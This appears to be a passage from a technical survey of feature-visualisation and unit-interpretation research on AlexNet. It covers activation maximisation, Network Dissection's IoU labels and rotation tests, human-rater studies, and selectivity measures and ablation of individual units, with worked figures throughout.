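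For an output unit, they start with the roughly 1,300 training images of its category. They describe each image by its 4,096 fc7 activations, compress these to 50 numbers and then to a position on a plane, and divide the plane into ten clusters. Similar images tend to fall into the same cluster. They average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and start activation maximisation from the blurry result instead of from random pixels. For a hidden unit, they start with the 1,000 images or patches from 50,000 validation images that excite it most.

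The images for the grocery store unit showed rows of produce, a cashier and the shop seen from the car park. Those for the bell pepper unit showed red, yellow and green peppers, singly and in groups. Those for the bow tie unit showed ties on a white background, on people and on cats. The facets, or different kinds of image that excite the same unit, hardly differed in conv1 and conv2. They differed in rotation, pose and colour from conv3 onwards, and in the number and kind of objects in higher layers.

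The starting image influences but does not fully determine the result. When the search for the fishing reel unit started from a picture of a fish on grass, it added more fish instead of reels, which suggests that fish raise this unit's activation. A stuffed pepper turned into a whole one, either because the unit ignores the stuffing or because whole peppers are more common in the training images. For one unit in the fully connected hidden layers, the search turned both a photocopier and a truck into a yellow dog.

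The method cannot count a unit's facets, because the researcher sets the number of clusters. It also cannot always separate a broad concept from several unrelated ones. The image it generated for one fc6 unit looked like something between a turtle and a scuba diver, and the 15 images that most excited the unit included turtles, divers, whales and sharks. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suggested the label "something underwater", but even with deconvolution they could not tell whether the unit really combines these things or whether their clusters had mixed different kinds of images.

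### Realism from an image generator

Images made with hand-designed regularisers still did not look like photographs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced most of these regularisers with a generator, a second network G that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained G to reconstruct photographs from CaffeNet activations. Each reconstruction had to resemble the original photograph in both its pixels and its activations, and it had to fool another network trained to tell reconstructions from real photographs.

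The search now changes the code y instead of the pixels:

y* = argmax over y of (aᵢ(G(y)) − 0.005 ‖y‖)

The final picture is G(y*). The code's values must also stay within a range based on real photographs. Codes modelled on fc6 gave the best results because each number in them affects the whole image, whereas codes from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments. The images for CaffeNet's output units showed table lamps, birds and lipsticks that looked almost real.

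The generator can add details that have no effect on the unit. Suppose a unit responds only to orange and black stripes. The generator learned from photographs, in which such stripes usually belong to tigers, so it may add a tiger's ears and legs. A viewer would then conclude that the unit detects tigers.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested whether the realism came only from the generator. They trained three new networks, each on 1,000 normal categories and an altered copy of each category. They altered the images by shuffling their quarters for the first network, swapping their colour channels for the second, and blurring them for the third. They then used the same generator on all the output units. Units for normal categories gave coherent, sharp pictures with natural colours, while units for altered categories gave cut-up objects, wrong colours or blur.

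So the generator can draw unnatural images when those images excite the unit, and the overall structure in the normal pictures must come at least partly from the units. However, the alterations were large, and all the units were output units trained directly on the altered images. The test therefore does not establish that every leg or background in a picture affects the unit's activation, especially for hidden units.

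A second experiment examined pictures that lacked structure, such as patches of fur for a dog category. In the training set, only 2% of school bus images showed a whole bus in a standard view and only 4% of Irish terrier images showed a whole dog, compared with 31% for table lamps and 49% for bramblings, a kind of finch. When the researchers moved the standard views of five such categories into separate categories and trained a new network, the new units produced pictures of whole buses and standing dogs. The missing structure therefore seems to come more from the training images than from a failure of the generator.

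The generator also produced poor images of human and animal faces for hidden units, although other methods had shown that AlexNet has channels for them. Its images got worse for networks less similar to CaffeNet. The researchers chose their settings by how good the images looked, but they found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated the unit. A convincing image is therefore not necessarily a better description of the unit. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) also lists a later method of this family, Plug & Play Generative Networks, which generates images step by step in the space of codes.

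### Can people use the pictures?

All these judgements rest on researchers looking at images and deciding what they show. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the images help people predict a unit's behaviour. The study tested units in InceptionV1, with optimised images made using Olah and colleagues' 2017 method.

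In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one channel, usually nine that excited it strongly and nine that excited it least. The references were either all optimised images or all photographs. The participant then saw two new photographs, one with a very high activation and one with a very low one, and had to pick the one with the high activation. Guessing would be right half the time.

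| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with optimised images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, 10 people | nine highest and nine lowest | 82% | 92% |
| II, 23 people | nine highest and nine lowest | 72% | 91% |
| II, 23 people | one highest | about 65% | 73% |

Optimised images clearly helped, since people without reference images did little better than chance. Photographs helped more, and in the first experiment people also answered 3.7 seconds faster with them. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels that researchers had selected as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones, which is some reassurance that the hand-picked examples in publications are not unusually easy.

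The task was deliberately easy, because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range. The results do not show how well people could predict moderate activations, which are far more common. The test images were photographs, which might seem to give photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to predict behaviour on natural images.

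That is a fair reply if the goal is prediction, but it does not solve the lawn mower problem. If grass excites a unit and most of the grass photographs that strongly activate it also contain mowers, a participant who believes the unit detects mowers will still usually pick the right photograph. Participants can do well by using any clue that accompanies a high activation, whether or not the clue causes the activation. The experiment therefore did not measure how well optimised images separate causes from things that merely occur alongside them, which is what their supporters value them for.

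It also did not measure AlexNet, whose channels and older optimisation methods could give different percentages. But the difficulty is probably not unique to InceptionV1. Gale and colleagues collected human ratings of AlexNet's optimised images. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) cites that work, along with Borowski and colleagues' study and later ones led by Zimmermann, as evidence that people often struggle to make sense of such images.

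### Different paths to the same activation

An optimised image and a photograph can both excite a unit strongly while activating different units in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues tested for this. They reasoned that if an optimised image for a cat unit contains the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in those earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does.

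Researchers measured how similar a standard network's activations are, at each layer, for two photographs of the same category. This is the highest similarity one can expect between a photograph and a good optimised image, meaning an image generated to excite a unit. For comparison, they also measured the similarity for photographs of different categories. They found that the network processes optimised images largely along different paths from photographs, and concluded that such images do not explain how networks process natural ones. They also built networks whose optimised images they could change at will while the networks' behaviour on photographs stayed almost the same.

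Part of the reason may be that optimisation pushes a unit far beyond its normal range. Geirhos and colleagues note that optimised images usually produce much higher activations than any photograph. They also proved that optimised images are guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general. A guarantee for a network would require knowing a lot about it beforehand.

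Optimised images are still useful without that guarantee. Borowski and colleagues' participants could not have reached 82% if the images were unrelated to how units respond to photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues still call them a useful tool. But an image can be a useful clue to what excites a unit and still be a poor account of how the network produces that activation. The best-supported labels for AlexNet's units are those that also fit the units' responses to photographs. The label for channel 151 is one of these, because the channel responded when people showed the network different kinds of faces in different poses and lighting.

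## Matching AlexNet's channels to named concepts: Network Dissection

Labelling channels by eye is slow, and two people can name the same images differently. Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the labelling in *Network Dissection* (2017). They took photographs in which people had outlined the objects, parts and materials, and found the regions where each channel was most active. They named each channel after the concept that its active regions overlapped most, and scored the overlap. Researchers can use these scores to count labelled channels and to compare layers and networks.

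### The labelled photographs

The photographs come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which merges five older collections. It covers 1,197 concepts of six types. According to conference slides by MIT CSAIL (2017), it contains 63,305 images.

| Type | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| scene | 468 | 38 |
| object | 584 | 491 |
| part | 234 | 854 |
| material | 32 | 1,703 |
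| texture | 47 | 140 |
| colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The six types add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to two of them. "Skyscraper", for instance, is both an object and a scene. (AlexNet also has 1,376 convolutional channels, but that is a coincidence.)

Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. Most other labels apply to particular pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in an original collection has the labels "cat", "leg" and a colour such as "black" in Broden. A program gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

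### From a map of activations to a label

For each channel, the method works as follows:

1. Pass every Broden image through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold T that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. Conv5 has 169 positions per image, so this selects about 53,000 positions out of 10.7 million, or fewer than one per image on average.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image. Each activation goes to the centre of its receptive field, and interpolation fills in the pixels between.
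4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T. These are the pixels on which the channel "fires".
5. Compare them with the pixels that carry each concept's label.

The comparison uses intersection over union, or IoU. If M is the set of pixels on which the channel fires and L is the set labelled with the concept, then

IoU = (sum of |M ∩ L| over images) / (sum of |M ∪ L| over images)

An IoU of 1 means the two sets are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. The sums include only images with at least one label of the same type as the concept, so firing in an image with no texture labels doesn't lower a channel's score for "striped".

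Bau and colleagues label each channel with the concept that has the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, they call the channel a detector for the concept. They score a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts with at least one detector in that layer.

### What an IoU of 0.04 means

The method makes high scores impossible for many concepts, so a cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a channel fires on 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 10% of them. Even if every firing pixel lies on the concept, the intersection is 0.5% and the union is 10%, so the IoU is only 0.05. The same arithmetic gives the maximum IoU for concepts of other sizes, and the accuracy a channel needs to pass the cut-off.

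| Pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Firing pixels that must lie on the concept to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | cannot pass |

So the cut-off is strict for common concepts and lenient for rarer ones. For a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels, a channel can pass even if 92% of the pixels where it fires lie outside the concept. That is still about 15 times the overlap expected by chance, so the label is informative, but calling the channel a "detector" overstates how selective it is. Such a channel could also pass the cut-off for several unrelated concepts. The method reports only the one with the highest IoU, so a polysemantic channel can get a single label.

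Colours illustrate the ceiling. Every pixel has exactly one of eleven colours, so a colour covers 9% of the pixels on average. A channel that fires on 0.5% of pixels cannot match any colour that covers more than 12.5%.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, varied the firing threshold from the top 0.25% to the top 4% of a channel's activations. At 0.5%, one channel matched horses and another matched paintings. At looser thresholds, both matched "brown" best. A channel can match both "horse" and "brown" if brown things activate it moderately and horses activate it strongly. The highest possible IoU also changes with the threshold, because a channel that fires on 4% of pixels can reach at most 0.4 for a concept covering 10%. Zhou and colleagues chose the 0.5% threshold to bring out specific concepts, so the labels describe the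 strongest 0.5% of a channel's activations and give little information about the rest.

### AlexNet trained on ImageNet

In conv1, 13 of the 96 channels pass the cut-off, according to MIT CSAIL's *13/96 units covering 7 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. Five are labelled "veined", one "frilly" and one "sky". The other six have colour labels (three red, one yellow, one purple and one blue).

This describes the layer poorly, because most of its filters detect edges, gratings and coloured blobs. Broden has no label for an edge at 45 degrees, so an edge filter gets the label of the nearest texture or no label at all.

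The method does better in conv5. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba found 49 channels that detect objects, covering 21 objects, most often dogs. This agrees with the earlier count in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, which found 15 dog detectors in the pooled output of the same layer.

### AlexNet trained on Places

An AlexNet trained to recognise scenes has different channels from one trained on ImageNet. Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted 81 object detectors for 40 objects in conv5 of a network trained on Places365, a dataset with 365 scene categories. The network's most common detectors were for water.

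MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* gives the best label for every conv5 channel in a network trained on the smaller Places205. Of the 99 channels that meet the IoU threshold, 51 detect objects, 36 textures, 5 scenes, 4 parts, 2 materials and 1 a colour. Six detect trees and five detect grass. The best match in the layer is a car detector with an IoU of 0.19.

The total is sensitive to the exact cut-off. In that list, 14 of the 99 detectors have an IoU that rounds to 0.04, and another ten channels that round to 0.04 fall just below the cut-off. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the order in which networks rank.

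| Training images | Layer | Types counted | Detectors | Different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | conv1 | all | 13 of 96 | 7 |
| ImageNet | conv5 | objects | 49 of 256 | 21 |
| Places205 | conv3 | all | 101 of 384 | 38 |
| Places205 | conv5 | all | 99 of 256 | 61 |
| Places205 | conv5 | objects | 51 of 256 | 31 |
| Places365 | conv5 | objects | 81 of 256 | 40 |

The conv3 row comes from MIT CSAIL's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. Conv3 has about as many detectors as conv5, but they cover far fewer concepts, with nine channels for grass and seven for trees. The comparison is rough because the conv5 list comes from a much later stage of training. Bau and colleagues saw the same general trend in the ImageNet and Places205 networks, where colours and textures dominate conv1 and conv2, and objects and parts become more common by conv5.

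### Do people accept the labels?

Bau and colleagues paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the labels. The results are for AlexNet trained on Places205, not ImageNet. This is easy to miss in the later article by Zhou and colleagues because it mentions both networks just before the table, but Bau and colleagues give the same figures and name the network.

For comparison, the study used human labels from earlier work, in which three people looked at each channel's top image patches and each wrote a short phrase with a confidence rating. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the most confident one if the three disagreed. Other raters then judged whether the phrase was valid, and only channels with a valid phrase counted as interpretable.

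For each interpretable channel, a new group of raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and voted on whether a given phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from people and some from Network Dissection. The raters saw them in random order and did not know the source of each phrase.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
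| Interpretable channels | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| of these, colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| of these, textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| of these, objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Human labels accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Automatic labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The 71% for conv5 is a share of the 194 interpretable channels, which makes about 138 channels, or 54% of the layer's 256. This count is well above the 99 detectors in MIT CSAIL's list for a Places205 network. The two counts may come from different stages of training, but the gap suggests that raters also accepted many labels with an IoU below 0.04.

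Acceptance also depends on the type of label. In conv5, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for objects but only 39% of those for textures, although they accepted 96% of the human texture labels. Textures, the type of automatic label that raters accepted least often, make up more than a third of the detectors in MIT CSAIL's conv5 list.

Some disagreements are about wording. The method labelled one conv4 channel "crosswalk", while people wrote "horizontal lines". It labelled another "chequered", while people wrote "windows". In both cases the top images probably fit either label. The raters saw only each channel's top images, so their votes do not measure how often a "car" channel responds to things other than cars. Gale and colleagues later measured this.

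### Rotating conv5

Network Dissection can also test whether AlexNet's individual units are easier to interpret than other directions in its activation space. Bau and colleagues quote an earlier claim by Szegedy and colleagues that random linear combinations of units are as interpretable as single units. If that is right, a researcher could find labels as good as those above along any direction.

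At each image position, conv5 produces 256 numbers, one per channel. Bau and colleagues multiplied this vector by a random rotation matrix Q to get 256 new units, then dissected those units exactly as before. Each new unit is a weighted sum of all the old channels. The squares of its 256 weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size, positive or negative. A grass channel therefore contributes only a little to any new unit.

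In the Places205 network, the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original, a figure that may not hold for ImageNet-AlexNet. Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer part of the way, using fractional powers of Q, and the number of unique detectors fell as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet. The number dropped significantly in both, and more in the Places365 network, which had more detectors to begin with.

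Rotation does not remove any information. If f(x) is conv5's output and g is the layers after it, then g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)), because Qᵀ reverses the rotation. Zhou and colleagues also tested this by taking the Places365 network, which had an accuracy of 50.3%, freezing everything up to pool5, and retraining fc6, fc7 and fc8 from random weights. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original pool5 and to 51.7% with a rotated one. The similar results are expected, since fc6 starts by multiplying its inputs by a matrix and can learn to undo the rotation. They confirm that two networks can classify about equally well even when one has far fewer readable units.

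The result is good evidence against the view that all directions are equally meaningful, at least in this layer and for Broden's concepts. It may also help explain why that view seemed plausible. For the concept "head", Zhou and colleagues found a rotated unit whose top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single channel's. Someone who looked only at the top images could easily have missed the difference.

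AlexNet's axes are not necessarily the best possible ones. A random direction in 256 dimensions mixes nearly all the channels, so it is a weak baseline. A carefully chosen combination of three or four channels might match a concept better than any single channel does, and researchers have since searched for such combinations. Some labels also remain after rotation. MIT CSAIL's *49/384 units covering 17 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists a fully rotated conv4 that still has detectors, many of them for "grid". A strong regular pattern probably excites many channels at once, so even a random mixture of them responds to it.

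The experiment also does not establish the cause. ReLU could help explain why a network uses its own axes, but the effect of batch normalisation suggests that ReLU is not the whole explanation.

### What training changes

Bau and colleagues trained several variants of the Places205 network to see what affects the number of detectors in conv5. Dropout switches off random units during training, and AlexNet uses it in the fully connected layers. Batch normalisation rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread over a batch of images.

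| Variant | Top-1 accuracy | Effect on conv5 |
|---|---|---|
| three new random starts | about 50.0% | similar number of detectors |
| no dropout | 49.2% | more texture detectors, fewer object detectors |
| batch normalisation in every convolutional layer | 50.5% | significantly fewer detectors |

The three runs from new starting weights gave similar totals, so the other two effects are probably not due to chance alone. With batch normalisation, the network still has ReLU and is slightly more accurate, but its channels are harder to label. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. They did not test this, and batch normalisation does not itself mix channels, because it rescales each one separately.

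The training images matter too. On the *Network Dissection* project page, Bau and colleagues rank Places365 above Places205, and Places205 above ImageNet. They reason that a scene contains several objects, so object detectors are useful for recognising it.

AlexNets trained without human labels have many texture detectors but few object detectors. One trained to add colour to black-and-white images developed almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never received colour as input. Another, trained to predict the sound accompanying a video frame, did develop some object and part detectors. MIT CSAIL's *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists cars, heads and hair for that network, along with many channels for "banded". Detectors for cars and people would help with the task because both make characteristic sounds.

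Wider layers have more unique detectors, up to a point. Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 channels, and connected the average of each channel's map directly to the output. Trained on Places365, this network was 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the standard one but had many more unique detectors. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, did not significantly increase the number. Part of the gain over the standard network may come from removing the fully connected layers rather than from the added width.

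Detectors for objects and parts begin to appear in conv5 after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through Places205. Much simpler matches appear earlier. MIT CSAIL's *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* shows conv4 after only about 1,100 steps, when a great many of its detectors are for grass. The layer already has more detectors than any layer in the table above, which is a good reason to count different concepts instead.

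A channel's label can also change during training. In the Places205 network, conv5 channels 74 and 108 matched roads before they became detectors for cars and airplanes.

### When a dog detector becomes a waterfall detector

Further training on a new task, called fine-tuning, can change a channel's label again. Of the 256 conv5 channels, 139 kept their labels when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-AlexNet on Places365, and 135 did when they fine-tuned a Places-AlexNet on ImageNet.

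The channels changed to suit the new task. When the Places network learned ImageNet, several of its channels became dog detectors. When the ImageNet network learned Places, two of its dog detectors became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in scene categories such as pastures and corrals. The number of different objects the ImageNet network detected fell at first and then rose, while the number the Places network detected slowly declined.

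Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 channels that changed in the ImageNet network by what the old and new concepts had in common.

| What the old and new concepts share | Channels |
|---|---|
| shape | 47 |
| texture | 31 |
| colour | 18 |
| type of object | 13 |
| nothing obvious | 8 |

Channel 15, for example, detected white dogs at first. Its best label then changed to "white", "crystalline" and finally "waterfall". White fur and falling water look similar, so the channel may have needed only a small adjustment for the new task. In 96 of the 117 channels, the old and new concepts shared a shape, texture or colour. This suggests that a label like "dog" can partly reflect a simpler visual pattern that dogs have.

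### Only the words in Broden

Network Dissection can label a channel only with a concept that Broden contains. Zhou and colleagues note that a channel might detect the corner of a room, for example, which Broden does not name. The method can also miss a channel that is too specific. A channel that responds only to the legs of wooden stools might not count as a detector, because its activations cover little of each chair and it would have a low IoU for "chair". The method also scores one channel at a time, so it cannot find a concept that several channels represent together.

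A channel without a label may therefore still be interpretable. The gap between human descriptions and automatic labels is widest in conv1, where people found valid descriptions for 57 channels but raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels for them. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the Broden dataset, whose colours and textures match good descriptions for only a minority of these channels.

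The vocabulary can also bias comparisons between networks. ImageNet-AlexNet has many dog detectors, but they count as only one unique detector, even if one channel responds to white dogs and another to brown ones. If a Places network has the same number of channels spread over beds, stoves and trains, each of those concepts is counted separately. Some of Places networks' lead over ImageNet networks may therefore come from how finely Broden divides the things each network has learned to distinguish.

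## How selective AlexNet's units are, and what removing them does

A label such as "dog" describes a channel's strongest activations. It doesn't show how the channel responds to other dog images and to images without dogs, or whether removing the channel would make the network worse at classifying dogs. Researchers have given conflicting answers, partly because they measured selectivity differently and partly because they tested different networks.

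### The claim that object detectors emerge

The dispute goes back to *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, which compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places. For each unit, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at the 60 images that activated it most, each reduced to the region that caused the activation. They named the images' shared theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and placed the theme in one of six groups, from simple colours to whole scenes. A unit's precision is the percentage of its 60 images that fit the theme.

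To find the image regions that affected each unit, the researchers covered each image with a small patch at about 5,000 different positions and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. In the ImageNet network, the regions that affected pool5 units were about 70 pixels wide on average, much smaller than the full receptive field.

About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, and the study used only these units to compare layers. Gale and colleagues later treated 75% as the criterion for an object detector. But the workers could name any theme, including "blue" or "vertical lines", so the 60% includes units that don't detect objects. Many themes in the ImageNet network were parts of objects, especially around conv4, while the Places network had more themes that were whole objects.

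Two further results suggest that the Places network relies on objects to recognise scenes. The researchers removed regions from bedroom photographs for as long as the network still recognised the scene, and the bed remained in 87% of cases. They also counted the units for each object. The counts correlated at 0.84 with how often an object was the most informative one for a scene category, but only at 0.54 with how common the object was. Neither result measures how reliably a single unit detects an object.

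### Four measures of selectivity

Precision depends only on the images that activate a unit most strongly. Gale and colleagues compared it with measures that use more of the unit's activations. They also simplified precision by calculating the share of a unit's top 60 images that belonged to their most common ImageNet class, instead of asking people to identify a theme.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had used class-conditional mean activation selectivity, or CCMAS, which they adapted from neuroscience:

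CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_notA) / (μ_A + μ_notA)

Here μ_A is the unit's mean activation over images of class A, the class with the highest mean, and μ_notA is its mean activation over all other images. A score of 0 means the unit has the same mean activation for every class, and a score of 1 means only images of class A activate it.

Recall at perfect precision is the share of a class's images that activate a unit more than any image from another class does. A unit that scores 100% is called localist, or a "grandmother cell", after the idea of a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother.

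Informedness allows some mistakes. For a given class and threshold, recall is the share of the class's images above the threshold, and specificity is the share of all other images below it. Then

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

A unit scores 0 if its activation is unrelated to the class and 1 if it detects the class perfectly. Each unit's score is the highest across all classes and thresholds.

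An earlier paper, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), used invented units to show how far the measures can diverge. Each unit responds to ten classes of 100 images.

| Invented unit | CCMAS | Precision | Recall at perfect precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| active for a single image | 1 | 11% | 1% |
| active for all of one class and nothing else | 1 | 100% | 100% |
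| active for everything, slightly more for one class | 0.06 | 100% | 100% |

A unit that responds to only one image gets the same perfect CCMAS score as a unit that responds to a whole class. A unit that separates its class perfectly but activates strongly for every image scores near zero.

### AlexNet's scores

Gale and colleagues ran the Caffe version of AlexNet on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They analysed 233 channels in conv5, 2,738 units in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7. None of these completely separated one class from the others. The averages below come from the 2019 paper, which calculated precision over the top 100 images instead of the top 60.

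| Mean score | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCMAS, highest class | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| CCMAS, second-highest class | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Precision | 9.6% | 12.1% | 15.4% |
| Recall at perfect precision | under 0.25% | under 0.25% | under 0.25% |

A CCMAS of 0.85 means that the unit's mean activation for its best class is about 12 times its mean for everything else. Such a high score doesn't show that the unit is selective for one class, because the second-best class usually scores almost as high. For example, fc7 unit 0 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans, at 14%. A likely reason is that many units output zero for most images, so their overall mean is low and several of the 1,000 classes will have means far above it.

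The low precision scores also need careful interpretation because ImageNet's classes are narrow. If a unit responded equally to 100 breeds of dog and to nothing else, its top 60 images would contain only one or two of any breed, so its precision for an ImageNet class would be about 3% at most. The Mechanical Turk workers would have called it a dog detector with a precision of 100%. Gale and colleagues' averages are therefore stronger evidence against units that detect single ImageNet classes than against units that detect broader categories.

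### Unit fc6.1199

Unit 1199 in fc6 does not have this problem, because the class it responds to most strongly is specific. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies. That is a precision of 98.3%, well above the 75% criterion for calling it a butterfly detector.

But those 59 images are only 4.8% of the 1,241 Monarchs that AlexNet classified correctly. The others are spread over the unit's whole range. Its mean activation for Monarchs is 39.2, but the most common value is zero, and 72 Monarchs have an activation of exactly zero. Examples with zero, average and maximum activation all show recognisable butterflies, so poor photographs do not explain the difference. Gale and colleagues concluded that it is misleading to call the unit a "Monarch butterfly detector".

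Its informedness is still high, at 0.82. Gale and colleagues don't report the unit's recall or specificity, but the 72 zeros limit both. Any useful threshold is above zero, so it misses at least 5.8% of the Monarchs, and recall can be at most 94.2%. Specificity must then be at least about 88% for informedness to reach 0.82. For example, a recall of 93% and a specificity of 89% would give 0.93 + 0.89 − 1 = 0.82.

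### The effect of a rare class

A detector with those values would catch 93% of the 1,241 Monarchs, or about 1,154. It would also let through 11% of the 720,295 other images, or about 79,232, so 98.6% of the images above its threshold would not be Monarchs.

The main reason is that Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the images. For an average class, which has about 722 images, a unit with the same recall and specificity would be wrong about 99.2% of the images it picked out. To reduce that share to 50% for Monarchs with the same recall, the unit would need a specificity of 99.84%.

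Gale and colleagues report false-alarm rates of over 99% as evidence that the units are poor detectors. They define the false-alarm rate as the share of images from other classes that lie above the threshold, which is 11% in the example. But the reported rates must be the share of images above the threshold that come from other classes, because if 99% of the other images were above the threshold, informedness could be at most 0.01. The share they report depends heavily on how rare the class is.

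The objection has limited force, because AlexNet does have to pick one class out of 1,000. In the example, knowing that the unit is above its threshold raises the probability of a Monarch from 0.17% to 1.4%, which is useful evidence but far from enough to identify the butterfly. A higher threshold makes the unit more reliable but also makes it miss more Monarchs, as the top 60 images illustrate. So the unit provides a good deal of information about Monarchs, but the network must combine it with information from other units.

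### Even the output units fail the strict test

Recall at perfect precision can also mislead, because it can be low even for an output unit that correctly identifies every image of its class. The analysis includes only images that AlexNet classified correctly, so the fc8 unit for goldfinches has the highest value of the 1,000 output units on every goldfinch image in it. Yet the unit's recall at perfect precision is 8.4%, which is among the highest in fc8, where the mean is about 5%.

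The score is low because classification compares different units on the same image, while the measure compares the same unit on different images. Suppose a photograph of a goldfinch gives the goldfinch unit a value of 15 and every other unit less than 10. A photograph of another bird gives the goldfinch unit 18 and the unit for that bird's class 25. AlexNet classifies both correctly, but the goldfinch unit has a higher value for the other bird than for the goldfinch.

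The softmax step after fc8 compares the units on each image. After softmax, the mean score rises to about 80%, and the goldfinch unit reaches 95.2%. Gale and colleagues acknowledged that the strict measure misses real selectivity, since almost all goldfinch images activate the fc8 goldfinch unit more than most other images do. But the hidden units' mean scores on the same measure are under 0.25%, compared with 5% for fc8, so the strictness of the measure cannot explain the whole result.

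### Naming the optimised images

Gale and colleagues also tested whether people could name what a unit responds to by looking at images optimised to activate it. They used Plug & Play Generative Networks to make 100 such images for each unit and showed them in a grid. The 333 participants said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it. Each grid received about five judgements.

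| | conv5 | fc6 | fc8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units shown | 256 | 2,048 | 995 |
| "Yes" answers | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units with at least 80% "yes" answers | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| of these, name matches the class with the highest recall at perfect precision | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |

The 4.3% in conv5 is 11 channels, including channel 183, which people called "dogs" and whose best class was the flat-coated retriever. In fc6, people saw green peppers or apples in the images for unit 319, whose best class was Granny Smith apples. The fc8 results show that the method works well when a unit has a definite class, although about 40% of the units there still fell short. For example, no participant found a common object in the images for the toy shop output unit.

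These figures may undercount the recognisable units in the hidden layers. The question excluded colours, textures and parts of objects, which account for many of the labels people have given AlexNet's channels. The generator may also have lowered the count, since an earlier one of the same family produced poor images of faces. Network Dissection, which uses a looser standard, found 49 object detectors in conv5, compared with the 11 channels found here.

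A unit can have a clear picture without being selective. Most of the hidden units that people could name had a recall at perfect precision well below 1%. Gale and colleagues found similar problems in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, two later convolutional networks. The units they chose, which Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors, missed many of their objects or responded to many other things.

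They concluded that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. The evidence from AlexNet supports this if a detector is a unit whose activation alone is enough to identify which ImageNet class is present. Researchers who call AlexNet units detectors usually mean only that most of a unit's strongest activations come from one kind of thing. Unit fc6.1199 easily meets this weaker standard but not the stronger one.

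### Removing one unit at a time

Researchers can't infer how important a unit is to the network from its selectivity alone. To measure its importance, they ablate the unit, usually by setting its activation to zero for every image, and measure how much worse the network performs.

AlexNet's best Monarch unit, fc6.1199, outputs zero for 72 of the Monarch images, so ablating it changes nothing on those images. AlexNet classified all 72 correctly.

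Morcos and colleagues asked whether selective units matter more than others. They tested a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. They computed each unit's CCMAS score, ablated the unit, and measured the increase in the network's overall error.

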